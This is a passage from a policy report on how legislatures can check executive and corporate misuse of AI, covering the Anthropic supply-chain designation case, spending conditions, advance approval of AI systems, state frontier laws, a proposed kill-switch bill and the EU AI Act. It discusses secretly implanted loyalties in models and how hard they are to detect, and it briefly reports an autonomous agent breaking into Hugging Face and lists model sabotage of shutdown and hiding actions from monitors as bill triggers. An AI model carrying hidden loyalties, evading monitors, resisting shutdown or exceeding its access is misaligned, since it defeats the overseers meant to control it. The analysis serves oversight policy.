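Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, so the company sued in two courts. One law covers contracts for military information systems. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had broken that law, retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond first. She noted that Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. But she left the department free to choose another supplier.

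The department had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude. Lamerton and Roger failed to find hidden loyalties by questioning models, which suggests that such a change could be hard to detect. But any supplier could secretly alter its models, and the department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' models.

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, could extend a ban to civilian agencies after a further review. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under this law because the judges did not want to manage the department's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions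 into Claude itself. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as writing that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

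On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach any contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own work, but the September ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it.

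If the ruling stands, it could also discourage companies from building AI that refuses illegal orders. Katsas accepted the department's fear that Claude might not do things it considers authorised and necessary. A president's lawyers could say the same of a model that refused to help detain legislators. Congress could prevent this by stating that a refusal required by law is not a supply-chain risk.

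### Why a supplier is a weak check

Once Anthropic delivered a model, it could not read the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. Its two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. If the department had broken them on a classified network, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it. Claude might still have refused some requests because of its training, unless the department had retrained it.

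A government can also turn to a supplier that raises fewer objections. Hegseth told Anthropic that many others had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The government needs only one company to accept its terms, and eight have agreed to supply the department's classified networks. If each had an independent 50% chance of rejecting a contract term, the chance that all eight would reject it would be one in 256 (0.5⁸).

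Refusing can also be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. Trade associations told the California court that other contractors feared the same treatment. A smaller company might have given in. Anthropic's refusal brought the argument into public view, and senators later introduced several of the year's military AI bills.

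### Putting the terms in law

If Congress banned the two uses that Anthropic refused, or allowed them only under strict conditions, those limits would automatically apply to every contract with the any-lawful-use clause, and no supplier could win business by offering looser terms. Congress would have to define the uses carefully. "Mass surveillance", for instance, could mean using AI to profile more than a set number of Americans without a court order.

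Someone would still have to notice violations, so Congress could make every contract require detailed logs for auditors and let a supplier's staff report suspected violations directly to the intelligence committees. Congress should also protect contractors' right to answer its questions. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* carries a notice that Trump has directed federal contractors to tell the White House about such questions and work with it on them. A president could use that arrangement to learn of an investigation early and press the contractor to say little.

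Congress could protect suppliers from retaliation by limiting both procurement laws to covert sabotage, so that they don't cover restrictions a company has stated openly. An American company should also get notice and a chance to respond before a designation takes effect, except in a real emergency. The official who assesses the risk should not also negotiate the contract. The department's rules assigned this assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it himself. Congress has to renew most of the Defense Production Act periodically, and it could use the next renewal to bar officials from using the Act to remove safety limits.

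These protections would not force an agency to buy anything. A hostile official could stop giving a company work, and the company would struggle to prove why. Hegseth's public posts made Anthropic's case much easier to prove than it would have been after a quiet refusal.

The law already required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered. He sent identical letters to six committees without that explanation, and Congress did not ask for it. A better law would make a designation lapse after, say, 30 days unless the committees had received a complete explanation. The department would then lose the designation if its letter was incomplete, even if no legislator followed up.

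### Several suppliers for critical systems

Trump and Hegseth allowed up to six months to replace Claude, which suggests that switching suppliers can be hard. Relying on one company also increases the danger if its AI has a secret loyalty. Congress could require at least two suppliers for the most sensitive work, such as selecting targets, screening intelligence and controlling access to military networks.

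As with weapons, a second supplier would add little protection if it sold the same model as the first. One company may also have trained its model on the other's output, which could pass on a hidden disposition. A law could require separate owners and separately trained models. It could also require the second supplier to handle a minimum share of the work, because a backup supplier that did no regular work could not take over quickly.

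Requiring more than one AI supplier would cost money and slow some purchases. Few companies make frontier AI, and vetting a new one for classified work can take a year or more. Congress could therefore begin with a few critical functions and allow temporary exceptions when no second supplier qualifies. It would also need to set minimum terms for all suppliers. Otherwise, each additional supplier would make it easier for a president to replace one that objected.

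### Conditions on spending

Congress can also put its rules in the bills that fund the department. In 2003, it did so to restrict Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme to search huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. That February, it barred agencies from deploying the system without a law specifically authorising it, except for military operations abroad and foreign intelligence about non-Americans. In September, it cut off most of the money. But a classified part of the law let some of the work continue, and reporters later found that parts of the programme had moved to the National Security Agency under new names. A spending ban on AI should therefore describe the forbidden activity, such as compiling profiles of Americans without a court order, and apply to every agency.

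Courts can enforce the conditions that legislatures attach to funding. Since 2014, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that defendants who had fully complied with those state laws could use the ban to stop their prosecutions. A ban on unapproved AI profiling could similarly protect defendants whose charges resulted from such profiling. It would help less against secret surveillance that never led to a trial.

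Conditions on spending usually last only as long as the money they come with, and many apply only to money in the same law. Conditions in the annual spending bills may therefore not cover money provided elsewhere, such as the about $150 billion that a separate law gave defence in 2025. Congress can include such money by applying a condition to funds from "this or any other Act". Officials who deliberately spend money that Congress has not provided commit a crime under the Antideficiency Act, but prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone with it.

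Appropriators could still add or strengthen conditions on AI in the 2027 defence spending bill, because Congress had not agreed on overall spending totals by late November 2026, according to Defense Daily. If Congress passes another temporary funding bill instead, that bill will normally carry over the previous year's conditions, and legislators would have to add any new ones explicitly. The White House wants special provisions in the temporary bill, including for munitions and the Golden Dome missile-defence project, so legislators could ask for limits on domestic AI surveillance in return.

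### When a president refuses to spend

Presidents sometimes impound money (refuse to spend what Congress has provided). Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress, and must release the money if Congress doesn't agree within 45 days of continuous session. In August 2025, Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. The Government Accountability Office considers this tactic illegal. In September 2025, the Supreme Court let him keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued, and the deadline for spending it passed.

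A president could use impoundment to defund safeguards, for example by buying an AI system but withholding the money for its testers, its auditors or a second supplier. Impoundment can't get around a ban on funding a system, because such a ban already requires the president not to spend the money.

Congress could make spending on an AI system depend on spending on independent tests. For example, an agency could be allowed to spend half of the system's budget at first, and the rest only after it had paid for the tests and the testers had reported to both parties on the relevant committee. A president who withheld the testing money would then also delay the system. This would work best for a system the president badly wanted.

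### Approval before deployment

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress vote on individual AI systems before agencies use them for the work that is easiest to abuse. He argues that one system could eventually do the work of a whole department, so its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head, whom the Senate already has to confirm.

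Congress would first list "protected use cases", for which using AI would be illegal unless a law specifically approved it. O'Keefe suggests including criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments inside the country. He gives the example of a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and the records of many agencies, finds possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. Each step might be lawful, but a president could use the system against opponents and leave allies alone.

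To get approval, the executive would give Congress a detailed proposal covering:

- the AI models in the system, its technical safeguards and the results of its tests;
- who could use it, and what they could and could not use it for;
- how Congress would monitor it, and which changes agencies could make later.

Congress could then amend the proposal, for example to limit the number of users, require regular reports or make the approval end automatically if the agency broke a condition. Federal employees who deliberately used an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who deliberately helped them.

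O'Keefe has argued for AI that follows the law, but he thinks legislators cannot write rules for every situation in advance. An AI system might find a legal loophole nobody had considered. Members of Congress could judge a particular system more easily, much as senators judge a nominee's record without first writing a legal definition of good character.

### Why this is not a legislative veto

O'Keefe's plan has to comply with INS v. Chadha, the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes. An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, but the law let either chamber of Congress overrule that decision, and the House did. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights in this way only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

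The plan follows that procedure because the original ban and each approval would be ordinary laws. No committee or single chamber could order an agency to switch off a system. Congress used much the same structure in 2003, when it required a new law before anyone could deploy Total Information Awareness.

Requiring approval in advance gives Congress a much stronger position than trying to stop a system later. The president would need majorities in both chambers to go ahead, as with emergency powers that expire automatically, rather than just enough votes to sustain a veto. Congress would still have to get the original ban past the president, perhaps in the NDAA. The president might then argue that the ban interferes with command of the armed forces, but that argument would be weaker for the domestic uses O'Keefe lists than for weapons on a foreign battlefield.

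### Delay, rubber-stamping and split systems

Ordinary legislation can take months, and a filibuster can block most bills. AI suppliers also replace their models often, so an approval that named one version could soon be out of date. Anthropic, for example, has to train a new model because it cannot update Claude like ordinary software. O'Keefe would let agencies develop and test systems without approval, exempt narrow AI that poses little danger, and allow routine changes such as security fixes.

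Congress could also guarantee a vote on each proposal within 60 days and exempt it from the filibuster, as it has done for some trade agreements. It could let an agency change models without a new vote if independent testers found that the replacement met the original conditions. Some delay would remain, but a new system for prosecuting Americans is rarely too urgent to wait two months.

Members could also approve whatever a president of their own party asked for. From 1990 to 2025, the Senate voted down no cabinet nominees, though several withdrew when they lacked support. O'Keefe proposes a new office of technical experts in Congress, with separate staff for the majority and the minority, so that opposition members could examine proposals independently. The opposition could publicise its findings, but a determined majority could still outvote it.

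A bad approval would also be hard to undo, because the president could veto a bill to withdraw it. Every approval should therefore expire after a year or two. A new Congress could then stop a system by not renewing its approval. This would give even a legislature full of loyalists a reason to think about who might use the system next.

Evasion may be the hardest problem. An agency could divide O'Keefe's crime-finding system into separate tools for combining records, looking for patterns and ranking suspects, and claim that each was a narrow system exempt from approval. It could also call a system a test while using it on a whole city, or pay a contractor to run it. American banking law makes it a crime to split up cash transactions to avoid reporting them. Congress could likewise treat tools that share data or pass results to one another as one system, whoever runs them. It could also limit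 how many real people a test affects.

An agency could still hide the connections between its tools, but the engineers who built the tools would probably know how they fitted together. If those engineers worked for a supplier, O'Keefe's penalties would give the company a reason to refuse the work, and the next company the agency asked would face the same penalties.

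## What can lawmakers require of AI companies without giving the executive too much power?

O'Keefe's penalties would not stop a company's own leaders from trying to seize power, or from secretly helping an ally in government do so. Those leaders control the most capable models before anyone outside the company has seen them. Lawmakers can require them to disclose more and accept outside checks. But in the United States, the official who enforces these requirements is often someone the president can dismiss, so a law that restrains AI companies can also strengthen the president.

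### Duties that could expose a plot inside a company

Davidson and colleagues imagine an AI company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers win the argument by saying these would harm productivity. If the chief executive later tells the system to plant a secret loyalty in the next model, it complies, because doing so isn't illegal. A legislature could close this gap by making it a crime to train a secret loyalty into an AI system, with an exception for supervised research.

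Such a ban would need ways to detect violations. Lawmakers could require companies to report what their unreleased models can do and how they are using their computing power. These reports might reveal a model far more capable than anything on sale, or a large unexplained training run. Davidson and colleagues want security that would stop anyone, including senior executives, from secretly altering a model's training or taking a copy with its limits removed. They also want outsiders to examine the training data and code, because questioning a model can easily fail to reveal a secret loyalty.

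Giving several independent organisations the same capabilities would reduce the advantage of a plotter inside an AI company. Employees need to be able to report a problem without losing their jobs. Because automation would leave fewer employees to report problems, Davidson and colleagues also recommend that AI systems used for AI research refuse to help anyone get round security or insert a secret loyalty.

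### What the state laws miss

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers several of these duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes by insiders and outsiders. They must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They must also report serious incidents.

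The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

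SB 53 deals with accidents, and with outsiders who misuse or steal a model, much better than with deliberate misuse by the people in charge. Suppose a chief executive has two trusted engineers train a hidden loyalty into a model that the government will buy. The change is authorised, because the chief executive ordered it, and the model has not evaded its developer's control. A bloodless seizure of power might cause neither 50 casualties nor a billion dollars of damage. The company might therefore have no duty to report any of this to the state.

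An engineer might still report a hidden loyalty. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, and an officer or director accused of wrongdoing does not automatically receive the report. But the law's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on the training team would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Making it a crime to train a hidden loyalty into an AI would bring reports of it under that law, which is another reason to do so.

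New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach on most points. But it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days California usually allows, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Faster reports would help more after an accident than against a chief executive who could decide that there was nothing to report. Illinois, whose legislature took up the subject in SB 315, also has a frontier safety law.

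Two other California bills concern the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and let people report their misconduct. More trustworthy auditors would be useful, but neither bill was designed to make them check whether a company's AI models are loyal to its own leaders.

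Legislators could fix much of this by amending existing laws. They could add the unlawful seizure of power to the list of catastrophic risks, and require two people from separate departments to approve any change to a model's training. They could also protect employees in every role. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would go further than California does by protecting staff and contractors who report, including to Congress, serious dangers to national security. It had not become law by late November 2026. Another bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, would support AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

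A duty to give outsiders access to AI models is the hardest to write. SB 53 provides for planning a public computing cluster, but doesn't make companies share their best models. A law could require a company that relies heavily on an unreleased model to let outside testers and the legislature's auditors use it too. They could do so on the company's computers, without copying the weights. The company would reasonably worry about leaks and misuse of a model whose safeguards were unfinished. Limiting access to a small group of vetted users would reduce those risks, but the company shouldn't choose all of them.

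### Who licenses the auditors?

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would create federal duties of this kind. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As introduced, the bill would also override state rules on these subjects.

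A new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Both officials would work for the president, so an administration could license only reviewers it trusted to go easy on a friendly company, then use a harsh review to suspend that company's rival.

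Congress could keep the duties but divide this power. If states could also license reviewers, a president could not control all of them. A reviewer could send its findings to the Commerce Department, both parties' committee leaders, and the company's home state at the same time. Keeping state laws as a minimum standard would also leave enforcement with attorneys general from both parties, but developers would have more paperwork.

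### The power to switch a model off

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants to pass the bill before this Congress ends, but it was still in committee in late November.

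The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model, disable it or cut off its users. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to find that one of the following had occurred outside a test:

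- someone or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- a model did something its developer or operator had not intended, which killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hid a capability, intention or action from a system for monitoring it or shutting it down;
- a model pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

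The third of these could apply if auditors discovered a secret loyalty in a model, and a shutdown order could then stop that model in many places at once. But the bill would not cover a chief executive plotting with an unreleased model, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that even the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

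A leader could also use the bill against political opponents. An order may require a company to suspend any "user" who the secretary says poses a risk of violating the law or the service's terms. Suppose that, a week before an election, the secretary announces that a popular model has hidden its actions from a monitor, and orders the company to cut off the opposition's campaign staff. The order is supposed to be proportionate to the incident, and a judge might well find that this one wasn't. But the company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during that time. The secretary would then have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal, and the election could be over by then.

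The company could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and gives the campaign no right to appeal. The company might not want to fight for one customer against a government that buys its products. Defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day. At the maximum, a company that earned just enough from its model to fall under the bill would lose a year's revenue from it in 25 days.

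The bill might also count an AI's refusal of an illegal order as a loss of control. Its examples of a loss of control include a model "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a high-stakes setting. If a government department operated the model and told it to help detain legislators, a refusal might meet that description. The developer could reply that it had intended the refusal, but because the bill says "developer or operator", disobeying the operator alone might still count. Congress should state that a refusal does not count as an incident if the developer designed it or the law requires it.

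Under the bill, companies would carry out the orders themselves, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to their servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Engineers would therefore see an abusive order and could refuse it or tell someone. The secretary would also have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. It exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws, has no expiry date, and lets the department redefine every year which companies and systems the bill covers.

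Making orders expire automatically unless the appeals court confirms them would do the most to prevent abuse. The court could have 72 hours to confirm each order, so the government would no longer benefit from delay. Under a similar rule in American surveillance law, the attorney general can approve emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to the FISA Court within seven days. Users cut off by an order should also have the right to go to court, and both parties' committee leaders should receive the order within a day.

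Presidents would have such power even if Congress rejected the bill. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic was suing the government over its Pentagon designation at the time, though the timing alone doesn't show a connection. A shutdown law with strict limits could be safer than improvised use of older powers, but only if Congress also stopped officials from using those powers to get around it.

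### Early access for the government

Other agencies gain power by getting early access to models. In June 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order to set up a voluntary system for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set a period of 90 days.

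Early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws could help the government and its partners fix those flaws at hospitals, banks and power companies before criminals get a similar tool. It also means a company's executives are no longer the only people who know what their best model can do, which is part of what Davidson and colleagues want.

A president planning to keep power could use the same month to have officials look for weaknesses in an opposition party's network, or in the phones of judges and journalists. The opposition might have to wait much longer than 30 days for the model, because the head start ends when trusted partners get it, and the public may get it later. This advantage is modest with today's systems. But if AI ever worked ten times as fast as a person, as in an example from Davidson and colleagues, a single copy could do about four years of an average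 American's work in 30 days.

The government also has a subtler influence because it helps choose the partners. An administration could favour utilities and election offices in friendly states and make the rest wait. The order makes access subject to protections on confidentiality, insider risk and use, but doesn't limit the government to defensive work. It doesn't require reports to Congress and has no expiry date. It does rule out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system could become the basis for stronger federal oversight. By the summer, the White House was discussing the framework with AI companies, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

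Court review would help little here, because the order creates no enforceable rights and a company that agrees to share its model has nothing to appeal. Reports to Congress would be more useful. They could list each model, which officials used it and for what, and which partners the government accepted or turned down. Better still, Congress could require that its own auditors get access on the same day as the NSA, so that the executive has no head start over the people supposed to check it. The auditors would need secure computers and enough staff to use the model well.

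### Banning AI that could overthrow a government

A much stronger bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill.

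Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is unusual in treating the ability to seize power as a reason to ban a system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of 3 September, included AI capable of disempowering humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The definition that Common Dreams quoted on 23 September refers only to "overthrowing the federal government". Dropping "undermining" was an improvement, because a president could have claimed that a model undermined the government by helping reporters investigate corruption.

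The sponsors also narrowed the general test. The earlier summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might have included systems that posed little danger. The later wording covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Even this leaves regulators with a difficult job, because whether an AI system could overthrow a government depends partly on what its owner connects it to. An AI system that is good at strategic planning is far more dangerous when it commands an army of drones than when it runs on an isolated computer.

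If the ban worked, it could prevent the most extreme forms of exclusive access, since nobody could lawfully have a superhuman system to themselves. It would do much less to prevent gradual entrenchment, because cheap clerical AI well below the bill's threshold could be enough for that.

The ban also has to bind the government. According to the summary, "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. Courts normally presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, and officials could make a similar argument about "entity". If they won, the military could build superintelligence while companies could not, and the law would give the president the exclusive access it was meant to prevent. The bill should therefore name federal agencies and their contractors.

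The new department would be valuable to a leader seeking to keep power. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage, approve or refuse their release, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It could approve an ally's model and leave a critic's application undecided. Someone supervising a model's destruction might keep a copy. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison and dissolution of the company, so few executives would risk defying the department. A board of experts would advise the department, but a secretary who wanted to help the president could ignore its advice.

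Congress could instead give these decisions to a commission with members from both parties and fixed terms. A commission would take longer to capture than a department under one secretary, but it could still be captured. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law limiting such dismissals. Congress could also set a deadline for each decision, require published reasons and allow a quick appeal to a court. When officials destroy a model, it could require outside witnesses from both parties' staffs.

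The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican Congress. Casar wants Democrats to make it a priority once they control both chambers. Even then, supporters would probably need enough Republican votes to override a veto from Trump, who told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

### If the government ran the project itself

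Some people want the government to lead the development of advanced AI rather than regulate the companies doing it. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. A single national project could use military-grade security to protect its models from foreign spies. It might also be easier to stop for safety tests, because the project would have no domestic competitors. Voters would also have some say over who leads it, since they can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

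The main objection is that such a project would create exclusive access by design. Davidson and colleagues consider the risk of a coup significantly higher when only one project is developing frontier AI. A president who controlled it would not have to persuade or threaten several companies, and no rival lab would have comparable tools to check its AI for secret loyalties. Elections would also be a weaker safeguard if the president controlled the best AI system for influencing them.

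Secrecy would make oversight even harder. During the Second World War, only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project while it spent about $2 billion. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in defence spending, agreed to drop an inquiry into one of its sites. He learned what the project was for only after he became president in April 1945.

After the Second World War, Congress gave itself more oversight of nuclear development. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put that work under a civilian commission of five members, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. It also created a joint committee of both chambers, limited how many members could come from one party, and required the commission to keep that committee "fully and currently informed". According to Forethought, a campaign by scientists, many of whom had worked on the bomb, helped support civilian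 control. The president still decided when to use nuclear weapons, so the Act is a better model for informing legislators than for limiting a president.

Forethought wants someone to design a government AI project before a crisis, because officials in a hurry will use whatever plan already exists. Its ideas include a board representing several groups, oversight that works despite secrecy, mandatory outside audits, an expiry date, and guarantees of access so that one company cannot control everything the project depends on.

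The board would need power over particular decisions, such as starting a large training run, copying the weights or giving an agency access. It could have seven members, with three from each main party's list of nominees and one independent. If each decision required five votes, neither party's nominees could approve one with only the independent's support. Each member could hold part of the digital key to the weights, so that an order from the president would not be enough to unlock them.

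Congressional leaders could not appoint those members themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that people whom Congress appoints cannot exercise executive power such as enforcing the law. The president could appoint them, with Senate approval, from lists that both parties drew up, but might claim a right to reject the lists or dismiss the members. Congress would be in a stronger position if it made the project's funding depend on a full board, because a president who emptied the board would then lose the money.

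If the project's legal authority expired but the president kept the finished model, the danger would remain without the oversight. The law should therefore require the key-holders to lock the weights when the authority expires, unless Congress renews it. Until then, Congress, the courts and several independent companies could get access to the same models as the executive, with stricter limits on capabilities that might help someone build a weapon.

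All these approvals would slow the project, and giving more people access would give foreign spies more targets. Those are serious drawbacks if the reason for a single project is a race with China. But much of the case for a single project is that it would improve security. Congress could require better security from several competing companies without merging them, and it would make sense to try that first. In the meantime, Congress could bar agencies from spending money on any centralised project that lacks a board, outside audits and an expiry date, so that a president could not start one in an emergency and promise the safeguards later.

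## How do the options differ in other democracies?

A prime minister could set up a government AI project faster than a president could. In a parliamentary system, the government holds office because most legislators support it, so it can usually pass the laws it wants. But those legislators can also vote the prime minister out.

### What a secure majority changes

In March 2025, Viktor Orbán's governing coalition in Hungary introduced a bill to let police use facial recognition on people who attended banned assemblies, including the Budapest Pride march. Parliament passed it the next day. A US president would have needed both chambers of Congress, and probably 60 senators to overcome a filibuster.

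A majority like Orbán's weakens several of the safeguards proposed for Congress. A prime minister can limit government AI quickly, but the next one can repeal the limits just as quickly. Conditions on spending are weaker because the government writes the budget and can resign or call an election if it loses the vote. O'Keefe's plan for legislators to approve each sensitive AI system in advance could become a formality. A rule that emergency powers lapse unless legislators vote to extend them would restrain only a minority government.

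The opposition therefore needs rights that the majority cannot easily take away. Germany's constitution requires the Bundestag, the lower house, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. Other parliaments could adopt that rule and give such committees access to the logs of government AI systems. In a coalition government, ministers from two parties could each hold one of the codes needed to use armed machines within the country, so that the prime minister could not deploy them without the other party's consent.

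Votes of no confidence rarely bring down a government with a secure majority. The last British government to lose one fell in 1979, by 311 votes to 310. Prime ministers more often leave because their own party abandons them, as the Conservatives abandoned Boris Johnson in 2022. This can happen within days, but only if colleagues are willing to act, and a leader can promote loyalists and push out critics beforehand.

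Legislators also have to be able to meet. In September 2019, UK Prime Minister Boris Johnson had Parliament suspended for five weeks during the dispute over leaving the European Union. The Supreme Court unanimously cancelled the suspension two weeks later. A law could prevent a prime minister from suspending parliament during an emergency or while a vote of no confidence is pending.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

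The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, does not cover AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a public body or a private company uses the system, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act would therefore not restrict an army's autonomous weapons or an intelligence agency's system for mapping an opposition party. The official justification, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*, is partly that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states.

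Because of the word "exclusively", the Act would still apply if an army lent a surveillance system to the police for ordinary policing. The Act counts preventing threats to "public security" as law enforcement, so a leader who wanted to escape the Act would call a protest a threat to national security instead. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on Verfassungsblog, argues that public and national security are hard to separate and that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that governments requiring phone companies to keep customers' data could not escape EU privacy law simply by citing national security. The court might narrow the AI Act's exclusion in the same way, but a case could take years.

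The most relevant practice the Act prohibits is police use of real-time facial recognition, or other remote biometric identification, in public places. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions that member states may choose to allow: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, and looking for suspects in serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

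Each use needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. In urgent cases, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours, according to *Prohibited AI Practices*. A 24-hour delay is too long to stop a seizure as fast as the one Yoon attempted in South Korea. A government could require police to notify the authority as soon as they switch the system on, which would take almost no effort.

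The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) notes that police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. If a government made attending a protest a crime, a photograph of someone in the crowd might count as such a fact. WilmerHale also points out that companies may still sell real-time identification systems. A police force could therefore have the cameras and software ready, and only the rules on use would prevent it from using them.

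Hungary's 2025 law exposes another weakness in the Act. Officers who compare footage with a database some time after a march may not be using a real-time system, although the Act's definition includes "limited short delays" to prevent evasion. Slower searches fall under the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which include approval by a court or similar authority. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes an amending law that postponed these rules, and those for facial recognition will not apply until December 2027.

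EU member states decide how to govern military and intelligence AI, whether to allow the three policing exceptions, and how far their own public bodies can be fined. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the bans on policing uses also rest on the EU's data protection powers. Denmark has an opt-out from EU justice and policing law, so these bans do not bind its police.

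EU member states are also subject to a court that no national majority controls. In October 2021, the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary system for judges. Penalties like this could make it expensive for a government to entrench itself gradually, but they depend on other European governments and institutions being willing to act.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

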